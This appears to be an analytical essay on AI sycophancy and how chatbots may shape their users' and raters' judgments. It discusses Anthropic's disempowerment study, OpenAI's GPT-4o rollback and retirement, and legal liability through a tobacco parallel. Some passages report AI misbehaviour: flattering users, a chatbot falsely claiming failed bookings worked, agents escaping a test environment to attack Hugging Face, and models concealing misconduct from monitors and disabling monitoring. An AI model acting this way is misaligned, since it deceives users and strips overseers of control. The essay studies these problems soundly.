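Experiments can't show how often people accept harmful flattery when they are free to leave. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads a user to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really her own, or act against her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user.

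To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. In the risky conversations, Claude tended to agree too readily with what users already believed, for example that a family member was spying on them, and seldom invented falsehoods. Users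 usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was more revealing in transcripts with signs of actual harm.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
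|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of disempowerment | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

People in the last group had often sent a message that Claude wrote for them, perhaps to a former partner, and then regretted it. One summary quotes "it wasn't me". They knew something had gone wrong, so they gave low ratings, which alerted the developer. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly still believed it and were pleased with the conversation. Leaving an assistant or rating it badly therefore protects people best against harms they recognize, and a changed belief can stop them from recognizing a harm.

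This finding comes closer to overseer shaping than most of the evidence so far, because users are among Claude's judges and some seem to have changed their minds during the conversation. But the ratings don't prove that the change made them easier to please. Someone who arrived half convinced of a conspiracy might have liked an agreeable answer just as much before her views changed. The ratings also cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

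The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. This rise may be consistent with the flat trend across 102 models, because the risk in a conversation depends on what the user brings to it as well as on the model, and the users who gave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

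They also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. Since larger groups offer more answers to choose from, disempowering answers should have been picked more often as the groups grew if the reward model favoured them, and less often if it penalized them.

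The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither strongly favoured disempowering answers, as users apparently did, nor did much to correct the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently, which could hide a small effect. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that recruited raters are less fond of misplaced agreement than people who vote on a public website. A developer that replaced such a reward model with its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably get more flattery.

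### How OpenAI withdrew an update within days

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already in use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

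Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could settle the matter, and it chose to go by the users' response.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, the quickest fix available. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

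The developer's exit worked well for this update, and D was less than a week. Users didn't have to notice the flattery or find another assistant. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and one decision protected far more of them than would have left on their own within five days.

But the episode also shows the importance of having a judge other than the users who liked the new version. OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and some of its staff knew them well. If those staff had spent months getting used to a flattering assistant, they might not have noticed anything odd. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases that its experts had doubts about, even when users rated them well.

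OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But it could make matters worse if some people grow more attached to a flattering assistant the longer they use it, because a longer horizon would then reward the attachment, as in Carroll and colleagues' constructed example.

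### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) collected the announcements that followed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Existing conversations switched automatically to the nearest version of GPT-5. Many users objected. Willison quotes one who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long conversations, and who said that GPT-5 had made it harder to work as before.

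The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*. By August 12, every paying user could choose GPT-4o again. Altman also said that GPT-5 would get a warmer personality, though one "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*.

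Shortly before the removal, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people who most needed protection from the model may therefore have been among those who most wanted to keep it. Removing it without warning could also have harmed them.

GPT-4o remained available for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Users got 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August. Only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and the company said that newer models now offered what people had missed. Business and education customers could use it within customized assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

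| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI removed | An update to GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| How long people had been using it | A few days | About 15 months | About 21 months |
| What replaced it | The version before the update | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with a choice of styles |
| Result | The removal lasted | Paying users got it back within days | The removal went ahead |

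The figure of 0.1 percent makes the attachment look smaller than it was. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Only paying customers had the option, so the share must have been higher among people who could choose. On the other hand, most people who used GPT-4o before August had evidently stopped using it, and loud complaints don't reliably show how many people feel strongly.

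### Whether this was created demand

OpenAI's difficulty in withdrawing GPT-4o doesn't show that it had created the demand for it. Demand creation needs a seller that tries to change what buyers want, and in August 2025 OpenAI was trying to move its customers to something else. Nobody missed GPT-4o before it existed, but the same was true of the novels in Hayek's reply to Galbraith.

Several ordinary explanations fit the complaints. Some people may always have liked a warm manner and found it in GPT-4o. Others had spent months learning to get good results from it and would have objected to any sudden replacement. Still others may have come to want an AI confidant only because they had used one. This last group is the closest to created demand, but it fits Galbraith's passive route, in which satisfying wants creates new ones, better than it fits the deliberate creation of demand.

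In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who didn't know which model they were talking to liked GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4o. This is weak evidence against the idea that people in general prefer GPT-4o when they first try it, and it makes habit or a learned taste a somewhat more likely explanation for users' attachment to it. But three minutes of investment advice is a poor test of a model that people valued for its emotional nuance. The participants also weren't the people who had complained, and OpenAI had made its newer models warmer by then.

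In a better test, a company would randomly give new users either GPT-4o or a less warm model for several months, then let them all choose between the two without knowing which was which. If those who had started with GPT-4o chose it much more often than the others did, using it had changed their preferences. If both groups chose it equally often, their taste for it didn't come from using it.

The complaints are also weak evidence of how users felt about the sycophantic April update, because OpenAI had withdrawn it more than three months before people asked for GPT-4o back. They may have missed a more moderate warmth, or a familiar tool. The evidence therefore supports describing their reaction as attachment, and possibly a learned taste, but not as demand that OpenAI set out to create.

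Even so, users' attachment to GPT-4o changed later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. If GPT-4o created its users' taste for warmth, this would be a case of one model changing the standard for the next, as in the earlier example of the forty raters. Without evidence about what those users wanted before GPT-4o, we can't distinguish this from a company adding a feature its customers asked for.

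Letting people choose a style also means that developers learn less from users leaving. Users who dislike flattery can turn it down instead of complaining or leaving, and those who want more can turn it up. Average satisfaction would rise, and the average level of flattery might stay flat, even if a small group ended up with an assistant that never contradicted them. Williams and colleagues' models similarly treated the vulnerable 2 percent of users differently, but those users had not chosen that treatment.

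### What it costs a user or a developer to leave

A user who leaves an assistant gives up her past conversations, its memory of her, and the habits she has formed around it. The company loses one customer and usually doesn't find out why. Many users have to leave before the company can see a pattern in its figures, and meanwhile the flattery continues for everyone who stays.

A developer can withdraw a flattering assistant for everyone at once, but it has more to lose than a user does. Attached customers may cancel, and a replacement may need months of training and testing. Withdrawing the assistant also gets harder the longer the developer waits, because users grow more attached. The April withdrawal was easy because the previous version was ready and nobody had had time to rely on the new one. By August, people had built work and routines around GPT-4o.

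Suppose a chatbot company that charges $20 a month is deciding whether to keep a flattering model. If it keeps the model, 300,000 subscribers will leave because they are tired of it. If it removes the model, 200,000 subscribers who are attached to it will leave instead, and the company will have to spend $5 million on retraining.

| | Soon after release | After 60,000 people have changed their minds |
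|---|---|---|
| Subscribers who leave if the model stays | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Subscribers who leave if the model goes | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Effect of removal on monthly revenue | +$2 million | −$400,000 |
| Time to recover the cost of retraining | 2.5 months | Never |

In the first column, the company has a good commercial reason to remove the model. In the second, 60,000 people who would have left because of the flattery have come to like it and would now leave without it. Each of them counts twice, because the company no longer loses that customer by keeping the model and would lose them by removing it. Removing the model therefore loses the company money, although the model is no better than before. Possible lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation could make removal the better commercial choice again.

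A company that considers only revenue will therefore be slowest to withdraw the models that have changed their users most. OpenAI removed GPT-4o only after it had built replacements with some of the same appeal and nearly everyone had stopped choosing the old model. It had acted much faster in April, when it withdrew an update that users in its own trial still seemed to like.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't always end the benefit of having changed users' standards. If people who learned to expect flattery rate the next model, D continues in that model. The developer can prevent some of this by leaving those users' ratings out of the next round of training. It can do much less about a model whose parameters it has published, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

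## Who answers in law for manipulation

A company that would lose money by withdrawing a flattering model may still withdraw it for fear of a lawsuit. In the last example, removing the model after 60,000 subscribers had come to like it would cost the company $9.8 million over the first year, including retraining. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each subscriber as one violation, the company could owe up to $150 million. If removing the model would avoid that penalty, removal is cheaper if the chance of having to pay is above about 6.5 percent.

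This expected penalty is L in the inequality for when shaping pays. It restrains a company only if the influence is illegal, someone can prove it, and the penalty comes soon enough to matter to the people responsible. For decades, American cigarette makers had little to fear on any of these points.

### Fifty years of tobacco

In 1999, the US government sued the major cigarette makers for misleading the public about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke. It brought the case, United States v. Philip Morris, under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had passed mainly to fight organized crime. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had broken this law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Much of the evidence came from the companies' internal documents.

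| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1953 | Tobacco executives meet to plan a joint response to research linking cigarettes with cancer |
| 1999 | The government sues |
| February 2005 | An appeals court rules that the government can't use RICO to take the companies' past profits |
| August 2006 | Kessler finds the companies liable |
| June 2010 | The Supreme Court declines to hear appeals from either side |
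| November 2012 | The court settles the wording of the corrective statements that the companies must publish |
| 2017 and 2018 | The statements appear in newspapers and on television |
| August 2022 | Shops have still not displayed them |

Some of Kessler's findings come close to demand creation. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) summarizes her discussion of evidence that the companies controlled nicotine levels to make sure smokers became addicted. An addicted smoker wants cigarettes in a way that a new smoker doesn't, so the product had changed its buyers. But the offence was fraud, which on this point consisted of the companies' false denial that they controlled nicotine for this purpose. A company that sold the same cigarettes and described them truthfully would have changed its customers without committing that offence.

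Kessler ordered the companies to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", publish the corrective statements, give the court detailed marketing data for ten years and make millions of documents public. She imposed no monetary remedies (*Tobacco Companies Found Guilty of Racketeering*, 2006). The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but the appeals court had ruled that RICO allows judges to prevent future violations, and that taking past profits would not do this. In *Court Ruling Puts Responsibility on Elected Officials To Rein In Tobacco Racketeers* (2006), William Corr of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids regretted that this ruling had constrained Kessler.

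In a separate settlement in 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Eight years later, Kessler still found them reasonably likely to break the law again, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. Two weeks after her ruling, several of them asked for permission to keep using terms such as "light" outside the United States, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, but she refused.

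Delay weakens the deterrent effect of any penalty. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a company planning its conduct in 1954 would have treated a $1 million fine it was sure to owe in 2006 as a cost of about $79,000. Its managers would also have expected to retire long before the fine was due. The corrective advertisements took another eleven years, because of what the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* calls "years of appeal and delay".

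We can't judge from one famous case how well the law deters companies in general, because companies that obeyed it never appeared in court. The case itself also shows some sign of deterrence. Kessler did not find the Liggett Group liable. Liggett had broken with the rest of the industry in 1997, when it settled lawsuits with a group of states and admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. Lawsuits got one company to tell the truth, though more than forty years after the executives' meeting.

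### Which kinds of influence are illegal

Most American cases against misleading businesses rely on broader rules than RICO, such as Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans certain manipulative techniques in AI systems.

| Rule | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it matters to their decisions |
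| US ban on unfair practices | A practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and its benefits don't outweigh it |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | A system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. People then make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely |

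Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which claimed that failed bookings had worked, would easily count as deceptive in the United States, because the claim is false and travellers rely on it. An assistant that takes every user's side in a family quarrel is harder to judge, because it gives opinions and its users may enjoy them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, might have a case if the company had advertised the assistant as impartial, or if users had suffered a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid. Creating a new want is not illegal in itself, so a company can persuade people to want a second coffee machine as long as its claims are true.

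Under Section 5, the business or person responsible for the practice is liable, even if nobody meant to mislead. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but the states have similar laws, most of which allow private claims.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that courts treat intent as important evidence even when the law doesn't require it. There is little precedent for what it would mean for an algorithm to intend something. Under one definition the paper discusses, a system intended a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it. A lawyer could probably show that the booking chatbot had an honest alternative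 and that lying earned it better ratings. Showing what it foresaw would take evidence about the model's internal workings, which researchers can't yet read reliably.

Willis also argues that personalization makes deception harder to prove. Courts usually consider how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, but a chatbot can give one user a message that nobody else sees. The company may be unable to monitor all these messages or recover them later. A regulator who tested the model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2 percent vulnerable users would mostly have received good advice.

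The EU ban applies if the objective or effect of the technique is to distort people's behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company planned it. Both the provider that puts a system on the market and an organization that uses it can be liable. The Act separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. That list doesn't include trusting chatbots too readily, which is how the researchers' notes described many of the vulnerable users.

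Both EU bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By late 2026, courts had had little time to interpret the bans, including which harms count as significant. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, which is when developers collect many of their ratings.

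### Why fining a developer may not change its model

An AI model owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to ..." (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But a fine affects a model only through its developer, which could pay the fine, put a warning on its website and leave the model unchanged.

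Companies have a milder form of the same problem. A sales representative who misleads customers doesn't usually pay her employer's fine. The employer may have to change how it calculates her commission, much as a developer would change a model's reward. But she can also read about the case and become more careful, because she could lose her job. A developer's loss in court won't make a model with fixed parameters more careful.

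When a model misleads its developer's own raters, nobody may be in a position to bring a claim. The forty raters who got used to answers without sources, for example, are workers rather than consumers, and they still get paid. The developer got worse ratings than it wanted, but it can't sue its own model. The developer's customers end up with answers that are hard to check.

A customer might have a claim if one of those answers caused her a loss, or if the developer had falsely advertised that its model always gave sources. Neither claim would depend on what had happened to the raters, which she would probably never find out. So L is close to zero for shaping raters, unless the product later harms somebody or the developer makes false claims about its oversight.

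### What the recent inquiries and lawsuits allege

The FTC has opened at least two inquiries into AI companies. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena doesn't mean that the FTC has accused either company of breaking the law. Both inquiries are about protecting consumers, and they would bear on overseer shaping only if the documents showed that a chatbot had changed its users and that the company had then trained on those users'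 ratings or continued use.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is more directly about influence. The state sued on June 1, 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its law against deceptive and unfair practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state alleges ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and causes behavioural addiction, while OpenAI falsely assured users that it was safe. As an example of the danger to minors, the complaint describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, which would make it harder for him to treat a penalty as an ordinary business expense.

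If Florida proves that ChatGPT causes addiction, it will have shown that the product changed what some users want. Those users also help evaluate ChatGPT, because OpenAI has trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the lawsuit is about harm to users, and Florida could win without showing that the addiction led anyone to rate ChatGPT more generously. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users by November. OpenAI has replied that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

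California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, is about a cyberattack. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. California accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants penalties and court-ordered changes. It also wants any profits from the alleged violations, a kind of remedy the tobacco judge could not order.

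Part of this lawsuit does concern overseers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", and he cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A model that wins approval by hiding its misconduct changes what its overseers believe, but not what they would approve of if they knew the truth. Bonta uses the alleged deception of monitors as evidence that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards, but the alleged victims are the public and OpenAI's customers.

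No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards since July.

### What a developer can inspect

California says OpenAI gave it little of what it subpoenaed: "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A developer has far better access to its own model than the state has to OpenAI. It can read what the model wrote, ask it the same question a thousand times, retrain it and restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. No regulator could rerun the 1950s under different rules to see whether a tobacco company would still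 have lied.

Anthropic used some of these powers after Claude models gained access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for other cases:

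- Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.
- In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
- It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other case as serious.

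The tobacco case took seven years to reach a ruling. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that within about a month of disclosing the first three incidents, the company had identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task as faults in the models' behaviour, and had made some changes. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI also reported slowing some training to improve safety.

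This is an advantage that AI oversight has over corporate regulation, but it only helps if the developer looks in the right place. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it while preparing for an outside review. In the final search, Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Anthropic had also overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report on risks from its models.

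METR's review of that report is the best outside check on how much Anthropic's inspections can establish. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A developer may therefore be unable to tell whether its model is safe even if it can read every transcript.

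Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither. The factories in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, had no say in who audited them. A separate assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but readers can't check the missing evidence.

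Legal liability gives a developer a reason to prevent manipulation, but it can also discourage the developer from studying it, and larger penalties strengthen both incentives. The cigarette makers' internal documents helped the government win its case, and a developer's study showing that its chatbot manipulates users could do the same for a state attorney general. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to let outsiders study manipulation, and that executives may stop funding internal research that threatens profits. Laws that require testing, or reduce penalties for companies that report their own findings, could weaken the incentive to avoid such research.

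An AI system's influence on its raters would be especially easy to overlook. Anthropic could search its transcripts for web addresses to find models that had been online, but a transcript doesn't show whether the person rating it used to have higher standards. To find out, a developer would have to test the raters, and neither Section 5 nor the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires this.
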